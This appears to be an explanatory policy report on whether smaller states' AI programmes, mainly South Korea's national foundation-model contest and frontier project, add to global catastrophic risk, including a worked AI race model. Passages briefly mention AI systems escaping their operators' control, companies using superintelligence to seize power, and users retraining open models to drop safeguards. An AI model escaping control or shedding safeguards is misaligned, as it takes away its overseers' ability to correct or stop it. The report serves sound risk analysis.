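# Does AI development by smaller states, such as North and South Korea, add to global catastrophic risk?

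## What the question means and how a smaller state could change the risk

Companies in the United States and China make the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many other states want AI capabilities too. South Korea funds national models, the United Arab Emirates buys chips to run at home, and North Korea pursues AI under international sanctions. Some researchers think this spread raises the chance of a global catastrophe. Others think the smaller programmes matter little compared with the rivalry between the United States and China. In this report, a "smaller" state is any state other than those two, so the term includes Britain, Japan and France. Writers on AI policy usually call the richer or more regionally influential ones middle powers.

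### How large a disaster has to be

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that severely harms people across the world, such as a nuclear war between great powers or an engineered pandemic. Writers differ widely on the minimum harm that counts. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in an early and influential definition, chose 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, chose one million deaths within at most several years, across at least several regions of the world. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions a much higher threshold, death or serious harm to more than 10 percent of humanity, which today is over 800 million people.

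About 78 million people live on the Korean Peninsula. A war that killed all of them would be among the worst events in history but would still fall far short of the 10 percent threshold. A war that killed one million Koreans and nobody else would reach the death toll that Maas and colleagues chose, but would not meet their requirement for geographical spread. They set an explicit minimum because military AI raises such edge cases, with projected deaths in the hundreds of thousands or the millions. A regional disaster therefore matters to global risk mostly because it could spread, for example if great powers joined the war or a pathogen crossed the border.

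### The AI terms, and who leads

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it performs well. Training and running a model both take compute, which is processing power from specialised chips in data centres. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

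As of December 2026, American companies lead in AI. Gul (2026) counts three American frontier leaders against dozens of strong Chinese contenders in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The American lead is larger in hardware than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Using a capability index that combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. More recent evidence conflicts. In October 2026, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked fourth on another index,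 three points below the best American model. A month later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind.

There is less data for the rest of the world. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored about 135 on the Epoch AI index. An American model had scored about 134 in October 2024, and the best American score by May 2025 was about 147. This suggests that France, one of the stronger smaller states, was at least half a year behind, though the comparison is now old.

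### Marginal risk

The useful quantity for one state is the difference its AI makes, or its marginal risk:

*marginal risk = P(catastrophe, given the state's AI) − P(catastrophe in the same world without it)*

A smaller state's AI development can reduce the risk or barely change it. Suppose a state spends two billion dollars on a model that helps hackers find flaws in software, when a foreign company already publishes one that does this equally well. The state's hackers could have downloaded the foreign model, so building another adds little direct danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the general rule that a published model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible.

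The programme may also add to the risk indirectly, because it trains engineers who may do better next time, and it may alarm a neighbour. A download has a smaller effect in both ways.

The comparison also has a known weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. Each new model looks only slightly worse than the last, but the small additions add up. In an invented example, a risk starts at 1 percent and thirty successive releases each multiply it by 1.05. Every release looks tolerable beside the one before, but the risk ends above 4 percent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses this problem most for open weights, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw one it hosts. The *International AI Safety Report*'s remedy is to fix a tolerable level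 of total risk first and measure each addition against that. Similarly, ten national programmes could each pass the download test and together still leave the world worse off, for instance if each one also publishes its weights.

### Four ways to obtain capability

A state can build, buy, copy or steal, and the choice affects who can stop it later.

Building means training a model domestically, which gives a state the most independence but also costs the most. Governments often call the aim "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state develops or runs under its own control to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, doubts that this aim is "more than a pipe dream" for middle powers, let alone poorer countries, if frontier AI keeps requiring colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital.

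Buying includes paying for access to a foreign model and hosting, which means filling data centres on a state's own soil with imported chips. The United Arab Emirates is the standard example. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, credits it with seeing early that it had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and with persuading Washington to change its export rules accordingly. The seller keeps leverage over the buyer, because an American company can close an account and the American government can attach conditions to the next shipment.

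Copying mostly means downloading open weights, which trail the best closed models by about four months, by Epoch AI's latest estimate. It can also mean distillation, which is training one's own model on the outputs of someone else's. Once a model has been downloaded, its supplier can't shut it off. Users have already retrained many open models to perform harmful tasks or drop their safeguards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

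Theft can target the weights of a closed model, the methods behind it, or the hardware. Maas and colleagues describe espionage and reverse engineering as valuable but limited ways for a military to keep pace with a rival's technology. That history may be a poor guide to stolen weights, because a spy who steals the plans for a jet engine still needs a factory that can build it. A stolen model can run as it is, given enough chips, although the thief does not get the next model. Smugglers also move chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips reached China illicitly through 2025, and trade data suggest that some of the chips went through Malaysia.

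### Four routes to catastrophe

The most obvious route is deliberate misuse, in which a government, or a group that it arms or fails to police, uses AI to do great harm. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for American policymakers, lists large-scale cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons among the existing dangers that AI makes worse. For terrorism, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) multiplies how often people attempt an attack by how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. The same calculation is useful for states. A government already has money, laboratories and trained staff, so AI may increase its chance of success less than it increases a lone attacker's, but a government can attempt far more damaging attacks to begin with. Evidence of large effects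 is still scarce. Several attackers used AI to plan plots in 2025, but Kempkey and colleagues find little sign that it improved the results much beyond what older methods would have achieved.

AI could cause harm that nobody intends if operators lose control of a system, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars could make this more likely, because a government under attack may deploy a system before its engineers have tested it properly. The government may also give the system powers that officials used to hold, at a time when nobody can monitor it closely. They concede that war could have the opposite effect, since commanders under fire may prefer weapons that behave predictably. They consider this the most speculative part of their work and decline to quantify it. The smaller state would also need a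 highly capable system, which rules out most smaller states for now if only frontier models are dangerous in this way.

A local crisis can draw in great powers. Here Kempkey and colleagues break the risk into four factors:

*rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)*

The last factor is easy to underrate because a small change in it can have a large effect. If leaders defuse 99 of every 100 such crises, and faster weapons and faked footage cut that to 98, the risk doubles, although the record of success looks almost the same. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Kempkey and colleagues treat this as a serious objection. They answer that the risk was high throughout but was held down by crisis managers, who had hours to decide and practised channels between the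 two capitals, and that AI could take away some of that time. They also allow that AI may improve early warning, and that the net increase in risk may be small.

The count of zero excludes the Korean War, which began between two Korean governments and drew in the United States and China. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Whether this was a great-power war depends on whether one considers China to have been a great power in 1950.

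Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work in order to beat a rival or avoid falling behind one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this pressure reduces caution, research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), and the chance to notice signs of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of an intense security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other into moving faster, and says loss of control is the danger policymakers know least about. A smaller state could add to this pressure by coming up close behind the leaders, or by supplying one of them with money, chips or lessons from a battlefield. The leaders might hurry because of its model even if the model itself were harmless. But it is hard to see why a laboratory in California would hurry because of a programme a year or more behind.

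### How a smaller state could lower the risk

A state can do safety research without having its own frontier model. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly published a test of how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Singapore has convened work on a shared research agenda that bears its name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open weights as a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo a release. Agreeing on such an agenda takes diplomacy as well as science, and a state outside the main rivalry may find it easier to host that work. It is unclear how far these agendas change what the leading companies do.

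Some smaller states also control parts of the AI supply chain that the leaders need. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and ASML in the Netherlands makes machinery that chip production depends on. Leicht raises the possibility that a middle power, desperate at being left behind, might use this control to slow AI progress everywhere, and counts that as a threat. Somebody who thinks the leaders are moving too fast would see the slowdown as reducing the risk. Its effect on risk depends on what the state demands in return, and on whether the leaders would give way or retaliate.

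AI development by smaller states could also make it harder for one group to seize power. Segal warns that companies that reach superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to do so. Other states would be harder to coerce if they had capable AI of their own. This benefit is the most awkward to claim, because the capability a state would use to resist domination is largely the one that others worry about it having.

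### Two opposed starting points

Leicht argues that smaller states matter because those that fall behind in AI may become dependent on China, obstruct the supply chain, or collapse economically and then lash out. None of these harms requires a smaller state to have good AI, and some result from its having too little, so the argument is hard to use as a case against national programmes. The opposing view, which Leicht also describes, is that only the United States and China matter. They hold far more compute, talent and state capacity than anyone else, so if their policies are right, the overall order will be right. The compute figures support this view, as does Segal's suggestion that AI which speeds up AI research could put the leaders permanently out of reach.

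The contrary view is that every added actor adds danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives two reasons. First, with more actors, there are more who might misuse the technology, including terrorists and rogue states. Second, each newcomer able to do frontier development would have to agree to any pause, and adds another place where an AI system could escape control. The second reason is stronger because it holds even if a state could copy an existing model. A copied model gives the state today's capability, but a team that can build the next model can refuse to stop. So far, this reason applies to few states.

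Much of the disagreement is about how capable a model must be before it is dangerous. If only the newest models can help cause a pandemic or escape their operators' control, the first view is close to right as long as the leaders keep those models to themselves. But if last year's models are enough, any state with the hardware to run them can already have them, and stopping one more national programme would come too late to help much. A border crisis may not require either kind of model, because an early-warning system that runs on ordinary software can mistake a flock of birds for a missile.

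## South Korea's national AI models

South Korea has the clearest claim to third place in AI, behind the United States and China. Edaily reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in August 2026. The government pays companies to train large models from scratch. The country also has an AI law, a safety institute, and two companies that make most of the specialised memory in the world's AI chips. If a smaller state's own models add to global risk, the effect should be visible in South Korea.

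### An elimination contest

In June 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) launched a contest to develop foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, alter and run without a foreign laboratory. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry gave several companies chips, data and money for hiring. It planned to test their models about every six months and move resources from the eliminated companies to those still competing.

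*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the selection process. Fifteen consortia applied, and the ministry chose five in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. NC AI came last in the first evaluation, in January 2026. The ministry also disqualified Naver, because its model used vision and audio components from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rules had been unclear, and the ministry decided only after the companies submitted their models that they could borrow foreign designs but had to train every component themselves. The start-up Motif Technologies won the vacant place.

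In August 2026 the ministry cut the field from four to three. The table's model sizes come from 서 (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, and its scores come from 서 (2026), *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. All four models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which saves compute. The score is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work.

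| Team | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 | Final round |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 | Final round |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 | Final round |

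Motif's model had the best index score but was eliminated, because the index counted for only 25 marks out of 100. A government agency's tests counted for 15, a panel of experts for 35 and ordinary users for 25. If the ministry converted index scores to marks proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only four marks. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the gap between first and last place was 2.4 marks among the experts and 5 among the users, and Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both groups. They find the result baffling. The users knew whose model they were testing, and the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". The ministry responded that Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable. Either way, the state is now backing weaker models than the best the country can make.

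### The money and the chips

The contest is cheap. Kan and colleagues put the government's total budget at about $350 million. Each team had about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the three remaining teams get about 1,000 each in the second half. Motif has fewer than 30 staff and has raised $17 million. The compute for its Motif 3 model, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

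In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Korean officials concluded that the contest was too small. They announced a separate frontier project in October. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in return for equity, with about 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion won for training data. The chip budget is roughly $285,000 per chip, so it presumably covers servers and networking too. Companies have to match the public money. An opposition lawmaker put the total at 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026).

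The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2, 2026. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that it gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, about 85 percent more than in 2026. The ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier project once the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February 2027. The two winners of the older contest are also due that month.

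Some Korean experts doubt that the two programmes make sense together. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the one from the contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objected that the target keeps moving, because the frontier will have advanced by next year.

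### How far behind the models are

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index in August and first among models from outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues call it the best open model from outside China, well ahead of the two best American open models. That is a striking result for a company of its size, but Motif 3 still trails the best open models, which are Chinese, and the best models overall, which are closed and American.

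Turning this into months is hard because Artificial Analysis keeps revising its tests. LG's first contest model, K-EXAONE, scored 32 in January 2026, but Artificial Analysis's page *K-EXAONE* now estimates the same model at 14. Scores from different versions of the tests can't be compared, so LG's scores of 32 in January and 31 in August do not show that its models failed to improve.

As a rough estimate, the three surviving teams were at least eight months behind the American frontier, and perhaps a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail that frontier by four months. Motif 3 trails those models, so it was probably more than four months behind when it came out. The surviving teams scored another 10 to 16 index points lower. Kan and colleagues say that a gap of 10 points or more has almost always meant a step change, like the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. That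 step took four to seven months, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a preview of o1 in September and the full version in December. The estimate adds the two gaps together, and it is very uncertain because such a step may take less time now that progress is faster.

The teams are also improving quickly. Upstage released a second model in August that scored 42. In November LG showed K-EXAONE 2.5, whose score on the company's composite of 24 measures rose by over 70 percent in eight weeks (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*). In LG's tests it scored 74.6 on automating office work, against 74.9 and 71.6 for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3. On a software engineering test it scored 59.2, against DeepSeek's 58.4. "Flash" usually denotes a developer's faster, cheaper model, so K-EXAONE 2.5 is closer to parity with China's second-tier models than with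 its best.

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in scores. The chips put a ceiling on what a contest team could have used. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. So 768 chips running for 180 days give:

*768 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations*

Kan and colleagues' figure of $15 million is consistent with this, since it would pay for the same number of chip-hours at about $4.50 each. The ceiling includes experiments, and the final training run was probably much smaller. A standard approximation of the number of operations in that run is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Assuming 20 trillion tokens, Motif 3 would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and K-EXAONE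 2.0 about 4.4 × 10²⁴. LG and SK Telecom may have used their own chips in addition to the government's.

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, nearly fifty times the ceiling for a Korean team a year later. The same approximation gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024. Korean teams were therefore working at about the scale of a good Chinese laboratory eighteen months earlier. The newest leading American and Chinese models surely used more, but their developers mostly do not publish the figures.

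The frontier project would change this. Even if a Vera Rubin chip were no faster than a B200, 10,000 of them running for six months would supply about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, still considers it unrealistic to compete with American companies as equals. In 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, he says the goal is a model close to China's best.

### Why Seoul wants its own models

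South Korea's strongest motive for building its own models is its dependence on the United States. Kan and colleagues point out that two American companies and the American government control access to the best models. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and two OpenAI models faced similar delays. A Korean hospital or bank that had built its work around one of these models would have had no recourse. Open Chinese models are a partial solution, but their licences are getting stricter and next year's models may not be open.

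Security became more prominent after Mythos. Ryu calls the planned model a national security and strategic asset, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that the frontier project is partly a response to cybersecurity threats. If foreign models can find flaws in Korean networks faster than people can fix them, a government would want a defensive model that it controls. Bae also fears that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could grow far wider.

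Most of the industrial case, by contrast, does not depend on a frontier model. Bae himself argues that factories and offices need AI that suits their field in cost, speed and security. The 2027 budget proposal also includes 250 billion won for a public chatbot service that runs on Korean models, and officials say the service could handle 10 million users a day (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

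Language matters too, though less than it once did, because the leading American models already write good Korean. The government spent about $45 million on data in the first round, much of it on Korean books, news and broadcasts. These sources may improve the models' local knowledge more than their grammar.

The programme mostly replaces South Korea's dependence on American models with a dependence on American chips. Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design AI processors, but Kan and colleagues judge them well behind Nvidia. South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but money alone can't guarantee it the newest chips. The country still gains some autonomy, because a supplier can close an account more easily than it can take back a chip that is already running.

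### The law, the institute and the Seoul commitments

South Korea's AI Basic Act, one of the first comprehensive AI laws in the world, took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it sets duties for "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care and hiring. Operators of the most powerful systems must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

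Those further duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also use the most advanced techniques and pose a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. The European Union's compute threshold for similar duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. By the estimate above, no contest team could have come near the Korean threshold on government chips, so the strictest part of the law does not apply to the models the government is funding. The law's maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

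The act also exempts AI used only for national defence or security, so it does not cover the armed forces' systems, which are the most likely to matter in a crisis with North Korea. The exemption may become more important because the 2027 budget funds AI models that control machines in defence as well as in manufacturing.

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute. It tests models, studies risks and works with its counterparts abroad, including on joint tests of AI agents. It has no power to block a model's release. The contest's published marking scheme has no separate category for safety, though the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management.

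Voluntary promises fill part of the gap. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including two Korean ones, Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a framework defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Naver published its framework within weeks. The framework covered both misuse and loss of control, and in it Naver promised to test its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their capability grew sixfold. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and Naver was the only Korean one.

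LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were not among the sixteen, though LG and SK Telecom signed a looser pledge on responsible AI at the same summit. So the contest removed Naver, the only entrant with a published frontier safety framework, over a dispute unrelated to safety, and the three remaining teams never made the commitment. They may still do careful work. According to Digital Today, LG says its in-house ethics committee checked the safety of the first K-EXAONE. But an internal committee is a much weaker assurance than a public threshold, because outsiders can't tell what would have led it to reject the model. Public cases of any Korean company delaying or changing a model because of such a framework are also hard to find, so even Naver's is largely untested.

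### Memory chips as leverage

An AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. Nearly all leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of memory so that data can reach the processor quickly enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Industry estimates for 2025 put the two Korean companies' combined share of the market at about four-fifths.

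South Korea has a far stronger position in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than in AI models. If every Korean model became unavailable, users could switch to a Chinese one that is at least as good. If the Korean companies stopped shipping HBM, Micron would need to raise its output about fivefold to fill the gap, which would take years of factory building. The shortage would affect frontier developers in both the United States and China.

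South Korea would find it hard to use that power. The two companies answer to shareholders and earn much of their profit from these sales. The country also relies on the United States for its defence and on American technology for its chip factories. Washington has already used this dependence. When it restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, it included Korean products made with American technology, and Seoul has so far complied.

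Seoul seems to want more AI in exchange for its memory chips. SK Telecom plans a two-gigawatt data centre with Vera Rubin systems that use SK Hynix memory. Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia has probably secured favourable prices and large volumes of high-bandwidth memory for 2027 as its ties with the wider SK group have deepened. They think such ties should help South Korea obtain leading chips, although no public agreement guarantees it a share. The companies involved have announced data centres worth $919 billion, which would draw 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, and much of that capacity may serve Anthropic or OpenAI.

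Korean industry therefore affects global risk mainly by helping the leaders in AI move faster. Anyone who thinks frontier AI is moving too quickly has more reason to worry about an extra HBM factory than about K-EXAONE. But Korean industry could also help enforce an agreement to limit large training runs, which would need to track AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix could help count the chips by reporting where their memory goes. None of this depends on the national models, because the two companies would sell the same memory if the contest had never happened.

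### Whether the programme adds risk

All four teams in the August round published their weights. LG and SK Telecom allow anyone to use and alter their models commercially, Upstage does too with a few naming conditions, and Motif requires permission for commercial use. Criminals can ignore a licence, so all four models are equally available for misuse. But better Chinese models were already available to download, so the Korean releases have added very little direct danger.

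That could change if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Korean models might then be the most capable that anyone could run without supervision, and each new release would extend what attackers can do. It could also change if the frontier project succeeds and its owners publish the resulting model. The project is partly intended for cyber defence, and a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Keeping the weights closed would reduce the benefit to Korean industry but avoid most of this risk.

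It is hard to tell whether these models have weaker safeguards, because few independent tests have examined how they handle dangerous requests. Motif has thirty people, so it can't have a large safety team, and its low budget is a reason to expect less testing, though not evidence that its model is unsafe.

South Korea also seems to be putting little pressure on the leading AI companies for now. A new competitor can make others hurry, but Ryu has said that South Korea isn't trying to match the American companies. Its aim of approaching China's best models would at most worry the Chinese companies that make them.

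The example the programme sets for other countries may matter more. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major nation state could afford to train a model like Motif 3, and they expect other countries to copy South Korea's expansion of domestic compute. Any pause would then need to include a team in each of those countries, a difficulty that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises. Motif 3 used far less compute than frontier models, so this concern is mostly about later models. It is still the best argument that the programme adds risk, and it would hold even if every Korean model were harmless.

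South Korea became an overseer of AI before it began its national model programme, and it could have remained one without it. This weakens the opposing claim that the programme makes the country a competent overseer. South Korea hosted the summit in May 2024, opened its institute that November and passed its act in December, while the contest began only in June 2025. The summit, and a law and an institute that most smaller states lack, do give the country unusual standing in oversight.

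The programme could still improve oversight. Engineers who have trained a large model know where to look for problems in other models, and the institute could ask for complete access to a Korean model, which it can't do with an American one. It is unclear whether it will get that access. The frontier project will be the first real test, since a six-month run on its 10,000 chips would pass the 10²⁶ threshold and could bring a Korean model under the strictest part of the act for the first time. The ministry that enforces the act also runs the project, and the government will own a stake in the company it regulates.

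## A model of what one more competitor does to a race

People who worry about race pressure expect each new national programme to make the other competitors less careful. Several researchers have used mathematical models to work out when that is true. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest, which later authors have extended. The model shows how an extra team could make the others less careful and when it would make no difference, but its percentages are not forecasts.

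### How the race works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

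A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. This lets the weakest possible team draw level with the strongest if µ = 1, but closes only a quarter of the gap between them if µ = 4.

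Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

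Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*, and the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/*n*, and each now carries an extra disaster risk of ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*) and therefore:

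*risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en, and 0 otherwise*

An extra team makes each existing team less likely to win. A team that expects to lose has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do, but it gains as much as before from moving ahead, so it takes fewer safety precautions.

With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but adding a third team raises it to 33 percent. With *e* = 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent.

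Each new team adds less risk than the one before. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 teams adds µ/(*en*(*n* + 1)) to the risk, so with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 the third team adds 17 percentage points and the ninth adds 1.4. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already counts eight developers whose models lead on quality and price, up from two developers three years earlier, so a smaller state would join late. With the same values, the formula gives eight teams a risk of 88 percent before anyone else joins, which is a good reason to trust the direction of its results more than their size.

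### When everyone can see the ranking

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To draw level with a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is *s* − Δ if it wins that way and (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. These are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake.

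If *e* = 0.5, the leader is at 0.9 and a rival is at 0.7, the gap is 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. Adding a third team at 0.3 does not change the risk, but adding one at 0.85 cuts the gap to 0.05 and raises the risk to 90 percent. A newcomer far ahead of everyone would make the race safer. At 1.3, if µ is high enough, the gap would be 0.4 and the risk 20 percent.

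South Korea's remaining contest teams are at least eight months behind the American frontier. They resemble the team at 0.3 because several American and Chinese developers are between them and the leader. In this version of the model, they have no effect on the leaders' safety. They would continue to have none through years of improvement, but their effect would rise sharply if one of them came within reach of first place.

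### When more teams can make a race safer

The rule that more teams mean more risk has an exception when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Strong teams then expect to win and take full precautions, while weak ones take more risks. A team with capability *c* has a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5 and two teams, any team with a capability above 1.5 is completely safe. With five teams, the threshold is 3.

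Extra teams therefore have two opposite effects on risk. They make a team of any given strength less careful, but they also make the winner more likely to be strong. The table shows the formulas' results for *e* = 0.5, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Nobody knows, µ = 1 | Own capability only, µ = 1 | All public, µ = 1 | Own capability only, µ = 4 | All public, µ = 4 |
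| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 6 | 67% | 76% | 72% | 6.4% | 31% |

When each team knows only its own ability and µ = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two, though six are more dangerous. This exception requires a race in which ability counts for much more than shortcuts. Frontier AI probably meets that condition, since a country with a fiftieth of the leaders' compute can't make up the difference by skipping safety tests. The assumption of secrecy fits less well, because developers publish benchmark scores and so know roughly where their rivals stand, although they may hide their newest models. If every team's ability is public, extra teams raise the average risk even at µ = 4.

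These averages also exaggerate the effect of a smaller state, because they are based on a newcomer that is as likely to be the best team as the worst.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, only the winning team can cause a disaster. Nobody can steal a losing team's AI or use it to design a pathogen, and it can't escape its operators. The model therefore leaves out misuse altogether, along with most of the ways a country far from the frontier could do harm.

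The model also assumes that the teams are alike. They draw their capabilities from the same range and feel the same enmity towards everyone, whereas South Korea has much less to fear from an American victory than North Korea does. The teams cannot form alliances in the model, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers to reduce the number of teams, *n*, and shared projects to reduce enmity, *e*.

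### Luck, and harm from the losers

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed two of these assumptions for a race between two states. They let luck affect the result. If a state's performance is *k* = *c* − *s*, then:

*P(state 1 wins) = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))*

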